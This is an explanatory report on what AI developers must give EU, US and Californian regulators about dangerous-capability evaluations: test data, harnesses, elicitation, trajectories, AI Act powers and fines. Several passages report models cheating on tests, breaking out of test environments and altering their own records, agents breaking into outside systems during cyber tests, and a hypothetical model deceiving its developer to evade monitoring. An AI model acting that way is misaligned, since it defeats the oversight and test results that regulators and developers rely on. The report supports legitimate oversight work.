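# What AI developers must show regulators about their safety evaluations, and what they may withhold

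## What an evaluation is made of and why developers guard it

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an artificial intelligence (AI) model could help someone do serious harm, or do it with little human direction. Companies that build the most capable models run these tests before release and report the results to the public and to governments. In the European Union (EU), the results go to the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises providers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) models. Providers can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by signing the voluntary *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025). Signatories must consider at least four risks: attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and the manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers. They send the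 AI Office a Model Report that sets out their tests, findings and safeguards.

A developer needs the results to decide whether to release a model and with what safeguards. Governments need them because they would otherwise have to guess. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, argues that thorough documentation helps governments avoid both too much caution and too little, and gives them time to prepare defences. The need is greatest when a developer plans to publish a model for anyone to download, because it usually cannot reverse that decision.

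An authority normally receives a score with some accompanying text. The full evaluation package also includes the test data, the code, the description of the method, the computing environment and the techniques that the testers used to bring out the model's full ability. It is not entirely clear how much of this package an authority can demand, although the Code of Practice lists its secure release to the AI Office as one way of showing that a result is reproducible.

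### An invented example: 200 cyber tasks

Suppose that a developer wants to know how well a new model can break into computers. In this invented example, the developer prepares 200 tasks. Each task gives the model a command line on an isolated network and asks it to break into a target machine and retrieve a hidden string of characters, which proves that it got in. The model attempts every task ten times because its behaviour varies from run to run. Each of the 2,000 attempts produces a trajectory, which is the full record of the instruction, the model's messages, every command it issued and everything the machines returned.

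The scale is realistic. *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, describes a run of 71 such tasks on nine models that produced 6,390 records, or ten attempts at each task by each model. Many of the records were as long as a novel.

Suppose 300 of the 2,000 attempts succeed, and the developer reports a success rate of 15%. One model could reach that figure by solving 30 tasks every time and the other 170 never. Another could reach it by solving 150 tasks twice in ten attempts. The first model solves 15% of the tasks at least once, and the second solves 75%. Testers call this measure pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts. If a model succeeds at a task with probability p each time, and the attempts are independent, that chance is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p at 0.2 and k at 10, it is about 89%. An authority worried about attackers who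 can keep trying should therefore care about pass@10.

The 1,700 failures also need explaining. In some, the model may have lacked the skill. In others, it may have refused, as its safety training taught it to, and an attacker who gets around the refusal will have a more capable model than the score indicates. In the AI Security Institute's run, one agent refused in 10% of its attempts and another set off the provider's detector for policy violations in 30%. Several agents gave up on hard tasks, and software bugs can also make a capable model fail. Successes can overstate a model's ability. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reports in *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* that it found and fixed cases in which models cheated on its tests. In the invented case, a model might read the hidden string from a file that the testers forgot to lock.

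Public reports seldom settle such doubts. McCaslin and colleagues find that these reports often omit basic details of method, and that some give results only for models with safeguards switched on. They also describe how OpenAI, when testing its o3 model, made a published multiple-choice test of laboratory protocols open-ended so that it would be harder. The change may well have improved the test, but a reader who knew only the test's name would have misread the score.

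### The five parts of the package

The test data in the invented case are the 200 task descriptions, the files that make up each target machine, the hidden strings and, ideally, a worked solution for every task. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, recommends worked solutions in its guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* because they prove that a task is solvable and that the scoring works. The guide adds that when a leading model fails a task on every one of many attempts, the usual cause is a broken task. A checker who has the data can find out whether the unsolved tasks are hard or faulty. The checker can also see whether the 200 tasks resemble attacks worth worrying about, which matters because a score of 15% means something very different on beginners' puzzles than on a power company's defences. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science,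 which joins public bodies from nine countries and the EU, advises evaluators in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) to inspect test items by hand where they can.

The harness is the code that gives the model its tasks and tools, records what it does and scores it. Anthropic distinguishes the evaluation harness, which runs and grades the test, from the agent harness or scaffold, which lets the model act by passing its commands to tools and returning the results. One program may combine both. By reading this code, a checker can discover that attempts ended after five minutes, or that the scoring script rejected correct answers. Anthropic gives an example from Terminal-Bench, a public set of command-line tasks. If a task asked for a script without saying where to save it, and the scoring code looked in only one place, a model could fail even if its script was correct.

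The third part is the written method with its scoring rules. It covers which tasks the developer chose, how it worded the prompts, how many attempts it allowed and what counted as success. Scoring is much harder when a second model grades long answers against a list of criteria than when the answer is a hidden string, and the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science wants evaluators to compare a sample of the model's grades with human judgement. The method should also define what a score means. McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to state which scores would point to a dangerous capability, which would count against one, and whether they chose those ranges before they ran the test. A checker who has the document and its earlier versions can see whether the developer dropped 50 awkward tasks, or decided that a score of 15% was harmless only after seeing the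 result. No common template exists yet. In January 2026, the US standards agency NIST wrote in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that consistent practices were "only beginning to emerge".

Testers use "computing environment" to mean the conditions of the run: the exact version of the model, the safeguards in force, the software versions, the computing power per attempt and the rules for network traffic. Anyone who wants to repeat the test needs these details. They also help a checker judge whether the first run was sound, since a model with an open internet connection may have looked up the solutions. The trajectories alone are not enough to judge this. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026), a classification of the ways test material reaches models, notes that a system that has broken out of its test environment can alter its own record. The checker then needs evidence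 from outside the run, such as logs of traffic at the edge of the network.

Elicitation, the fifth part, is the technical work of getting a model to perform as well as it can in a test. The AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists several techniques: prompts that make a model plan or break a task into steps, access to tools, picking the best of many answers, a scaffold that guides repeated attempts, and groups of model copies that criticise one another. Fine-tuning, a short round of extra training, is another. These techniques can change a score a lot, so a checker who does not know which ones the developer used cannot tell whether a score of 15% is close to the model's limit or far below it. Under the Code of Practice, signatories must at least match the elicitation that a realistic attacker could manage. Developers have published little about how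 they do this. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, compared public documents for eight developers' models from late 2025 and found no mention of elicitation for the models of Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. OpenAI reported repeated attempts and tool use in its cyber tests of GPT-5, but did not say which tests used custom training, scaffolds or special prompts.

Unlike the other items, the 2,000 trajectories are produced by running the package. For many questions they are still the most useful thing to have, because a checker can read why an attempt failed without any access to the model.

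### Four reasons to withhold, and one complication

Developers have commercial reasons to keep some of this private. A business secret is commercially valuable information that the law protects because its holder keeps it secret. The agent harness and the elicitation techniques are the most likely to qualify. A scaffold that makes a model better at breaking into networks may also make it better at writing software for paying customers. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, accept that showing outsiders the design of a scaffold could expose such know-how, and that evaluators who work for several developers could unintentionally carry it from one to another. The argument is much weaker for a developer that runs a public test on publicly available software, because only a handful of settings remain secret.

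Security is a separate reason to guard an evaluation. Anyone who copies a model's weights, the numbers it acquired in training, has the model. An evaluation package need not contain the weights, but it may contain the layout of the network or a list of the tricks that got past the model's safeguards. Even the probabilities that a model assigns to its words can let an evaluator work out details of its size and architecture, as Charnock and colleagues explain. It is hard to judge how large these dangers are in practice. In Compare the Cloud's *RUSI report finds AI safety evaluations riddled with security gaps*, an account of work at a British defence think tank, the researcher Louise Marie Hurel calls the risks of outside access "poorly mapped".

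Some evaluation material is dangerous whoever owns it. A good answer to a question about enhancing a virus, for example, is a set of instructions for doing so. McCaslin and colleagues show how a developer might publish such an item with redactions. Their specimen blacks out the name of the pathogen, the genetic change and about 600 words of laboratory steps, but leaves legible the form of the question and its difficulty relative to the rest of the test. In the cyber example, the 300 successful trajectories are step-by-step examples of break-ins. That hardly matters if the target machines exist only for the exercise, but it matters a great deal if some tasks rely on unrepaired flaws in software that hospitals use. Elicitation methods can raise the same worry. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) notes that methods for drawing out more dangerous capabilities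 "could be sensitive to share".

The remaining reason to guard an evaluation is to keep it useful. If its tasks and answers get into training data, later models can score well from memory, a problem researchers call contamination. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites one study that found strong evidence of contamination in roughly half of 31 models, and another in which scores were more inflated when more material had leaked and when the model was larger. The usual defences are to keep tasks private, to store answers separately from questions, and to plant canary strings, unique markers that let developers recognise test files and leave them out of training. *M-GATE* (2026), a language benchmark, withholds only its live test items and publishes its method, results and some sample questions. That is a sensible minimum, but *LLM Olympiad* (2026) notes that private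 tests give up the later openness that makes it possible to audit a result.

A regulator that trains no models does not contaminate a test by reading it, and it has its own interest in keeping the test out of training data. Contamination is therefore a good reason to withhold a test only if the material might spread beyond the regulator.

A developer may not own everything in the package. Suppose that 50 of the 200 tasks come from a security firm under a licence that forbids passing them on. Even if the developer were willing to show them, it would need the firm's consent. Sometimes the developer will not have the test questions at all. Outside evaluators often want to hide their questions from the developer for fear that they will end up in training data, and the Code of Practice bars signatories from storing or analysing the inputs and outputs of outside test runs without the evaluators'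 express permission. Trask and colleagues went further in a pilot with a Google model, which hid the evaluators' prompts from Google and the model from the evaluators, so an authority that wanted those prompts would have to ask the evaluators.

For the invented cyber evaluation, the reasons fall on the parts roughly as follows.

| Material | Business secret | Security of the model | Dangerous content | Value of an unseen test | Third party may own it |
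|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test data with answers | Some | Little | Strong if the flaws are real | Strong | Often |
| Harness code | Strong if built in-house | Some | Little | Only if answers sit in the code | Sometimes |
| Written method and scoring rules | Little | Little | Little | Only if the rules give answers away | Sometimes |
| Computing environment | Some | Strong | Little | Little | Rarely |
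| Elicitation techniques | Strong | Strong if they defeat safeguards | Some | Little | Sometimes |
| Trajectories | Some | Some | Strong if the flaws are real | Strong | Where the tasks are licensed |

The written method is the easiest part of an evaluation to share, while the trajectories are among the hardest because a single record can contain the task, its solution, the scaffold's prompts and a working attack.

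### Who is asking

The strength of a developer's reasons for withholding material also depends on who would receive it. Competitors and would-be attackers can read anything a developer publishes, and publication can't be undone. The Code of Practice therefore asks signatories to publish only a summary of the Model Report, where one is needed to assess or reduce the risks, and lets them remove anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

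Outside evaluators work under an agreement with the developer. The Code of Practice entitles them to adequate access to the model and to information such as test sets and earlier results, to the extent that the risk and the evaluation method require it. In return, they must have proper security and agree to protect commercial confidences. Charnock and colleagues sort what developers might tell evaluators about internal tests into three levels. At the lowest, evaluators receive only assurances. For example, OpenAI once told METR, a non-profit evaluator, that METR's findings did not contradict the company's own. The middle level adds a description of the method, the sample size and the margins of error, and the highest includes full reports and transcripts. Evaluators can also vouch for material that the public never sees. McCaslin and colleagues propose that a developer leave hazardous details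 out of its public report, show them to an independent body, and publish that body's statement about them.

A regulator differs from both because it neither competes with the developer nor depends on the developer's goodwill for its next contract. The Code of Practice requires signatories to keep a detailed description of their evaluations, including results and strategies, ready for the AI Office on request. Signatories may remove commercial information from the public summary, but this duty includes no similar allowance. A regulator can also act on what it reads, however, so a developer that hands over 2,000 trajectories may be giving it evidence for a case against the developer. That risk gives the developer a motive for withholding them that none of the four reasons covers, and an authority has no cause to respect it.

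## What European law makes a developer hand over

The AI Office gets evaluation material in stages. Companies that signed the Code of Practice send some of it unprompted and must send more when the AI Office asks. Beyond that, the AI Act lets the European Commission, acting through the AI Office, compel any provider to answer questions or give access to its model. The AI Office can get more of the evaluation material in the later stages, but it has to justify using them.

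Article 53 of the Act requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, including an account of their testing and its results, and to give it to the AI Office on request. Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", which are roughly those whose training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*. Their providers must test them with state-of-the-art methods, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. For these models, an annex to the Act also requires a detailed description of the evaluation strategy, including its criteria and metrics. None of these provisions lists test questions, harness code or trajectories. The Code supplies most of the detail, but following it does not conclusively prove compliance with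 the Act.

### What signatories send unprompted

The AI Office first receives the Framework, a signatory's standing plan for assessing and limiting risk. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, requires a signatory to give the AI Office unredacted access to the Framework and every update within five business days of approving them (Measure 1.4). The Framework contains no test results, but it normally has to define measurable capability levels and describe the safeguards a model would need at each level. In the invented cyber evaluation, the AI Office could therefore compare the 15% success rate with a threshold the developer had set beforehand. Updates include a log of changes with reasons, so a developer that raised the threshold after a bad result would have to explain why.

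Signatories submit most of their evaluation material in the Model Report, which is normally due by the time the model goes on the market. Measure 7.3 requires them to include every test result that helps in understanding the model's systemic risks. They must describe the tasks, how they ran and scored the tests, and how they elicited the model's abilities. They must also compare the scores with human performance, where applicable, and across versions of the model. The developer in the example would have to describe its 200 tasks, scoring script and scaffold, but would not have to attach them.

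It is unclear how detailed these descriptions must be. One of the Code's recitals ties the level of detail to the size of the risk, and small companies may write less. Officials might disagree about whether a single paragraph about the scaffold is enough.

Signatories must supply some original material with the report, including at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. These samples may be whole trajectories. Five out of 2,000 attempts is 0.25%, which may be too few to show much, although even one trajectory can reveal a whole task. The developer draws the sample itself, but must add any trajectory that materially affects the understanding of a risk. If the model had cheated on 40 tasks, or broken out of the test network once, the developer could not leave out those records just because the random draw missed them.

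Signatories must send the AI Office their Model Report without redactions, even of commercially valuable or dangerous content, unless national security law requires them (Measure 7.7). This exception applies to any national security law that binds the signatory, so its scope may depend on the law of a country outside the EU. For example, a US company that used classified help to write a test of a model's nuclear-weapons knowledge could probably withhold the questions. Signatories may remove sensitive commercial information from the public summary (Measure 10.2), and they need not publish a summary for a model that is no riskier than one they have already assessed.

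A signatory that the AI Office considers to be acting in good faith may also delay the full report by up to 15 business days and send an interim version in the meantime. The interim version must justify the decision to release the model but can omit the test descriptions and samples. The AI Office might then supervise a model for three weeks without knowing in detail how the developer tested it.

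Signatories include reports by outside evaluators only as far as existing confidentiality obligations allow, and the evaluators keep control over publication. A contract between a developer and an evaluator could therefore keep a report from the AI Office, at least until the Commission uses its legal powers.

Signatories must update the Model Reports for their most capable models at least every six months, unless a model has not changed or a better one is about to replace it. They must also update a Model Report when something undermines their case for releasing the model, such as a serious incident or a much better way of testing.

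The Code also requires a separate report after a serious incident. For a serious cybersecurity breach, a signatory must send an initial report within five days of learning that its model was involved, and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The final report must analyse the cause and describe the model's outputs, the inputs that led to them and any safeguards that failed. When the breach starts inside a test, as several did in 2026, the trajectories are the obvious evidence for that analysis. Signatories may redact these reports only where other EU law requires it. The AI Office can therefore get closer to the raw records of an evaluation that causes a breach than to those of one that goes as planned.

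### What signatories send on request

The AI Office can ask for more samples from an evaluation, and the signatory must then supply "a sufficiently large number" of them. The Code sets no upper limit on that number. The AI Office could reasonably ask for a few hundred trajectories to find out whether the 1,700 failed attempts reflect refusals or a lack of skill. But the samples must still be random, so an official who wanted all ten attempts at one suspicious task would need the developer to agree, or would have to make a formal request under the Act.

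The file that signatories keep ready for the AI Office (Measure 10.1) describes in detail the model's evaluations, its safeguards and the products the developer has built it into. It also describes the model's architecture more fully than the Model Report does. Signatories keep the file for at least ten years after the model goes on the market.

They must also keep track of the key decisions in their risk assessment and of their reasons for choosing a particular method. The Code does not define "key decision". If the developer in the example had started with 250 tasks and dropped 50 awkward ones, that choice would probably count, and the AI Office could ask for the reasons. The developer does not have to keep these records in one place and may compile them when the AI Office asks.

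Apart from the samples, the AI Office still receives only descriptions at this stage. The Code does not require a developer to hand over the 200 tasks or the harness on request. Because the Code makes no allowance for commercial secrets here, a developer that wants to protect its scaffold will probably describe it vaguely, and the AI Office then has to decide whether the description is detailed enough.

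### Proof that a result is reproducible

The Code mentions the whole evaluation package only in its glossary, where it defines reproducibility as the ability to get consistent results from the same data, code, methods and conditions. Reproducibility is part of the "high scientific and technical rigour" with which signatories must run their main evaluations.

The definition then lists ways to show that an evaluation is reproducible. Peer reviewers can approve it, or an independent third party can repeat it. The signatory can also securely release "adequate amounts" of all five parts of the package to the AI Office, or rely on public interfaces, technical standards and tools.

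Releasing the package is therefore optional. The definition introduces its list with "may be shown by, e.g." and connects the entries with "and/or". The glossary defines "including" as introducing the minimum that a term requires, and Samwald and colleagues use that word in many other places, but here they chose "e.g.". A signatory that refused to release its harness would not break the Code for that reason alone. It would still need an evaluation that others could reproduce, and it would need to show that it had one if the AI Office asked.

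Releasing the package to the AI Office may be hard to avoid in practice. Suppose the developer wrote the 200 cyber tasks itself and built its own harness. Public tools would then do little to show that anyone else would get 15%. Peer reviewers would have to see the package or trust the developer's description, and an outsider who repeated the run would need nearly all of it. Some independent party has to see the package, though the developer can choose which one. If no outsider has seen it, release to the AI Office is the only option on the list that would help. The Code requires independent outside testing for most models with systemic risk, but an outside evaluator that uses its own tasks produces a new result rather than reproducing the first.

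"Adequate amounts" is just as unsettled. For the cyber evaluation, it might mean 20 tasks and a working harness, enough for a partial check, or it might mean everything. The developer could argue that the Code makes scrutiny proportionate to risk. The AI Office could reply that the Code also calls for an interpretation that serves risk assessment, and that nobody can confirm a score on 200 tasks by running 20. The AI Office seems to have the better argument when the developer used that score to justify releasing the model.

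The requirement applies to the full assessment that signatories carry out before release and after major changes, but not to the lighter tests they run along the way, such as automated checks during training. A worrying score from one of those checks may therefore come without proof that it is reproducible.

### What the Commission can compel

The European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, according to its *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. Its powers apply to both signatories and non-signatories. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* adds that the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that postpones many of the Act's other duties, does not directly affect these powers.

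Article 91 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission require a provider's documentation and any additional information needed to assess compliance with Articles 53 and 55, as Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information, set a deadline and warn of fines. The European Commission's *Article 91* notes that the AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the provider first. The Act does not exempt business secrets from such a request, but Article 78 requires officials to keep them confidential.

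"Information" in Article 91 may cover a folder of test files or a program, though a developer could argue that it means only answers and documents. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which lays down the procedure for evaluations and fines, provides some indirect evidence for the broader reading. One of its rules sets out how companies submit documents, "source code or any other information", which treats source code as a kind of information. That rule concerns a company's defence against preliminary findings, but it would be odd if code counted as information there and not under Article 91.

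Necessity is probably the more serious limit. For the cyber evaluation, the AI Office could argue that Article 55 requires state-of-the-art testing, that some of the failed attempts look like software faults, and that only the harness code can show whether they were. A developer would struggle to resist that request, but could much more easily resist a demand for everything behind every test in case some of it proved useful.

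Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate a model itself when the answers to an Article 91 request are not enough to assess compliance. It can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel of independent experts that advises the AI Office. The Commission can appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation, and it can demand access to the model through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code.

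The implementing regulation sets out what this access may involve. It has been in force since 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Under Article 2, the Commission may ask for the source code, the weights and access to the infrastructure that hosts the model. It may also ask to inspect and change the state of the system while the model is running. Access may include everything the provider's own employees can reach. The Commission's decision must specify the technical means and a deadline, and the access must suit the aims of the evaluation. The provider may not impose constraints that materially impede the evaluation, and the Commission may tell it to switch off logging.

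This is broad access to a model, but it may not extend to the tests the developer ran on it. The list in Article 2 does not mention test data or harness code, though the AI Office could argue that it is entitled to both. Someone on the developer's evaluation team can presumably open the folder with the 200 tasks, so employee-level access would include that folder. The list also includes "source code" without limiting it to the model's own code, so the term could cover the harness.

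A developer would answer that everything on the list is a way to access the model. The regulation requires providers to open all the "elements of the general-purpose AI model" that the evaluation needs, and a test question is not an element of a model. The developer seems to be right about test data. The harness is a less clear case because it runs the model, and some developers may have built the two to work together. A harness that can run any company's model looks much more like a separate product.

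The dispute matters less than it might seem, because Article 92 is meant to let the Commission run its own tests. An official who wants to check the developer's test would do better to request the package under Article 91. The AI Office could also combine the two powers by obtaining the harness and tasks as information under Article 91 and then running them on the model under Article 92.

The Act has different rules for high-risk AI systems, which are systems for sensitive uses such as screening job applicants. As adopted in 2024, Article 74 gives the authorities that supervise these systems full access to the data that providers used for training, validation and testing. Access to source code is much more limited. Under Article 74(13), an authority must make a reasoned request and must need the code to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements. It must also have exhausted the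 checks it can make with the data and documentation, or found them insufficient.

Article 92 attaches no such condition to source code, so the Commission can ask for it as soon as it has grounds for an evaluation. Article 74 expressly lists test data, but Article 92 does not. A developer could argue from this omission that legislators chose not to grant access to test data for general-purpose models. The AI Office could answer that legislators had no need to list test data in Article 92, because Article 91 already covers any necessary additional information. Neither argument seems conclusive.

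For each part of the evaluation package, the routes lead roughly this far.

| Part of the package | Model Report | On request under the Code | Article 91 | Article 92 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test data with answers | Description, plus whatever the samples contain | More random samples | If necessary to assess compliance | Probably not |
| Harness code | Description at most | Detailed description | If necessary to assess compliance | Open to argument |
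| Written method and scoring rules | Description | Detailed description | Yes, as documentation | Probably not |
| Computing environment | Description | Detailed description | If necessary to assess compliance | Yes, for infrastructure that hosts the model |
| Elicitation techniques | Description | Detailed description | If necessary to assess compliance | Open to argument |
| Trajectories | At least five per evaluation, plus any that matter to a risk | More random samples | If necessary to assess compliance | New ones from the Commission's own tests |

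### Non-signatories and fines

TechBriefly reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic committed to the Code in 2025 and that Meta publicly refused. The European Commission has since reported that most of the relevant providers have signed. A company that has not signed does not have to give the AI Office a Framework, a Model Report in the Code's form or random samples. It must still comply with Articles 53 and 55, show the Commission that its alternative means of complying are adequate, and respond to requests under Articles 91 and 92.

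Declining to sign the Code may not save a company much work. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, takes the requests as a sign that the AI Office expects companies to sign the Code or comply with its three chapters in another way. The Commission promises signatories a lighter burden and more legal certainty. A company that files no Model Report should probably expect more questions, because the AI Office starts out knowing less about it.

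Under Article 101 as adopted, the Commission can fine a provider of general-purpose models for breaching its duties, failing to comply with an information request, giving misleading answers, or refusing access to a model. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The percentage is the higher figure once turnover passes €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

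The Commission can impose these fines for breaching the Act, but not for breaching the Code alone. A signatory that sent three samples instead of five would have broken a voluntary commitment, but it could try to show that it had met Article 55 by other means. Refusing a formal request under Article 91 is much riskier because the refusal is itself a ground for a fine.

The Commission has five years from the conduct in question to impose a fine, and each request for information restarts that period, up to a normal limit of ten years. In urgent cases, if there is a risk of serious damage and the provider appears to have broken the Act, the implementing regulation lets the Commission order interim measures before it opens proceedings. These may include keeping a model off the market.

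### What the AI Office has asked for so far

Before August 2026, the AI Office relied on providers to cooperate voluntarily. In March, an official said that some smaller providers were forthcoming but larger ones were hesitant to share information (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*).

Access to models was just as uneven. In May, OpenAI offered the Commission access to its GPT-5.5 Cyber model, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. By then the Commission had met with Anthropic four or five times about its Mythos model, but they had not yet discussed access, although Britain's AI Security Institute had already tested the model. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office work on AI safety* reports that Anthropic offered ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access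 to Mythos. Neither article mentions any offer of the test data or code behind the companies' own results.

Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said that access to models would become mandatory "where necessary" once the powers took effect, Agence Europe reports. She was answering a question about whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules on advanced models. The Commission has started with a milder power, the formal request for information. The AI Office sent its first requests on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler and to Wright (2026), in *AI Round-Up*. Mondaq's date of 29 August cannot be right, because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported the requests on 26 August.

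The Commission sent questions about safety and security to some developers of the most advanced models. Virkkunen told Euractiv that it wanted to know how they protected their models from theft, by people or by AI. It also asked how much access they gave to outside evaluators, what they did with safety recommendations from outside, and how they monitored a model after release. She said some providers received no request because the Commission was already in close dialogue with them. Separate requests, on copyright and training data, went to more than 30 companies.

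The AI Office titled the August letters "Simple request for information". Euractiv reports that companies are legally obliged to respond, but that the Commission would send a second request before it could fine a company for silence. Article 101 as adopted does not mention this extra step. Mondaq describes a similar sequence for certain AI systems, where a provider need not answer a simple request but must not answer it falsely. A developer may therefore get a warning before it can be fined for not responding, but giving a misleading answer to the first request is already a legal risk.

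Questions became more pointed after a series of accidents. OpenAI revealed in July that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, during a test. Anthropic then disclosed that Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. Commission officials told reporters that both companies had informed the Commission before going public, according to Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026).

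By November, Virkkunen was less satisfied. In ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), she confirmed that the companies had been reporting incidents but said the Commission lacked an overall picture. It had learned of some cases from the press, and the companies did not always know what their agents were doing. The Commission therefore asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred, which were in Europe and which models were involved. This is a weakness of self-reporting duties, since a developer cannot report an event it has not noticed.

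The sources disagree about when the Commission sent these questions. In remarks reported by ECO, Virkkunen gave the date as Friday 6 November. Bloomberg, citing unnamed people, dates them to October. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, published after a meeting of the scientific panel on 9 October, also describes a request about incidents. The Commission may have approached the companies in October and sent further questions in November. Virkkunen's date is the best evidence for the November questions because she gave it on the record within days. The companies replied on 24 November, according to *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages des agents* on the French technology site KultureGeek, which appears to be the only source for that date.

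None of these accounts describes a request for test data, harness code or a batch of trajectories, though the letters may contain more than officials have disclosed. The AI Office may lack the staff to use such material. Agence Europe reports that 40 of the office's 140 staff work on AI safety, and one evaluation like the invented one produces 2,000 trajectories. Lawfare cites a report in which the organisation Pour Demain calls for at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission is also building secure test environments to examine advanced models itself, and is in close contact with OpenAI and Anthropic about them.

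The incidents have raised the question of whether the Act covers models that are still in testing. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers conclude that these models are not covered, Punto Informatico reports. If those lawyers are right, a developer could refuse to hand over the trajectories from a test that went wrong before release.

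A Commission official quoted by the same outlet reads the exclusion more narrowly. The official said the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but the Act would apply once a model got out of its test environment and affected the EU market, which the official thought had happened with Hugging Face. Article 55 partly supports this view because it requires providers to assess risks that may stem from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. It is less clear that an attack from inside a test amounts to placing a model on the market, and the courts may have to decide.

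Bloomberg reported in early December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic that month or in January, possibly for failing to assess risks properly during internal research. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. Formal proceedings would be a step towards a fine, but they would not give the AI Office more access to evaluation material, because the Commission can already use Articles 91 and 92 without them.

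## What authorities in the United States, Britain and China ask for

California and New York require developers to publish summaries of their test results, but neither state's law on advanced models includes a power like the Commission's to demand further information. From 2028, Illinois will let an outside auditor see more. The US federal government and Britain depend on voluntary agreements, which have given officials access to models rather than to the developers' own tests. China makes providers of public chatbots submit their test questions, which concern prohibited content rather than dangerous capabilities.

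### California: summaries for the public and the state

California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, covers models whose training took more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Its main duties fall on "large frontier developers", whose annual revenues, including those of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), these companies must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they set capability thresholds, assess models against them and use outside evaluators. They must publish and justify any material change to the framework within 30 days.

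A large developer must also publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified model. The report summarises the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Developers usually publish a system card with a new model, and that is enough if it contains this information.

SB 53 doesn't specify how detailed a summary must be. In the invented cyber evaluation, the developer could report a success rate of 15% without describing its scaffold or the number of attempts per task. But the law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Reporting only the 15% might be misleading if the developer knew that the model had solved 75% of the tasks at least once, although the law excuses statements made reasonably and in good faith.

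Developers may redact what they publish when necessary to protect trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the character of each redaction and justify it, as far as they can without revealing what they are protecting. They must also keep the unredacted information for five years, but this duty covers only what they wrote in the document and then removed. A developer that never described its harness has no description to keep. SB 53 also does not let the state's Office of Emergency Services ask for the unredacted version, though the attorney general might obtain it in a lawsuit.

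Large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their own internal use of a model, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they choose. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, legislators removed these assessments from the public disclosure requirements and made the summaries confidential. The grounds for redaction apply only to published documents, but developers write the summaries themselves and can leave information out.

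These summaries can cover models that the developer has not released, so California can get some information about them. How far the AI Act applies to such models is disputed. But the summaries give California only the developer's conclusions, and SB 53 does not entitle the state to the trajectories.

It also requires little detail in incident reports. A developer has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", and the report needs only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved internal use. Most qualifying events involve death, injury or damage on a catastrophic scale. An incident in which a model broke out of a cyber test and entered another company's network would probably not qualify on those grounds. It might qualify if the model had deceived its developer to get around monitoring, provided that this greatly increased the risk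 and the test was not designed to provoke such behaviour.

An employee could still pass raw evaluation material to the state. If staff who assess or manage these risks reasonably believe that the developer has broken the law or created a specific and substantial danger, SB 53 bars the developer from punishing them for giving information to the attorney general. A member of the evaluation team could report, for example, that the developer had dropped 50 awkward tasks before calculating its score. The committee notes that legislators removed contractors from this protection, so it may not cover a developer's outside testers.

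A violation can cost a large developer up to $1 million, a maximum that legislators cut from $10 million, according to the committee. EU fines can be hundreds of times larger, so a developer that breaks the rules to protect a valuable scaffold risks a much smaller fine in California.

### California's laws on auditors

In September 2026 California adopted two more laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, which regulate the people who check AI systems. Neither gives the state access to a developer's test data or code.

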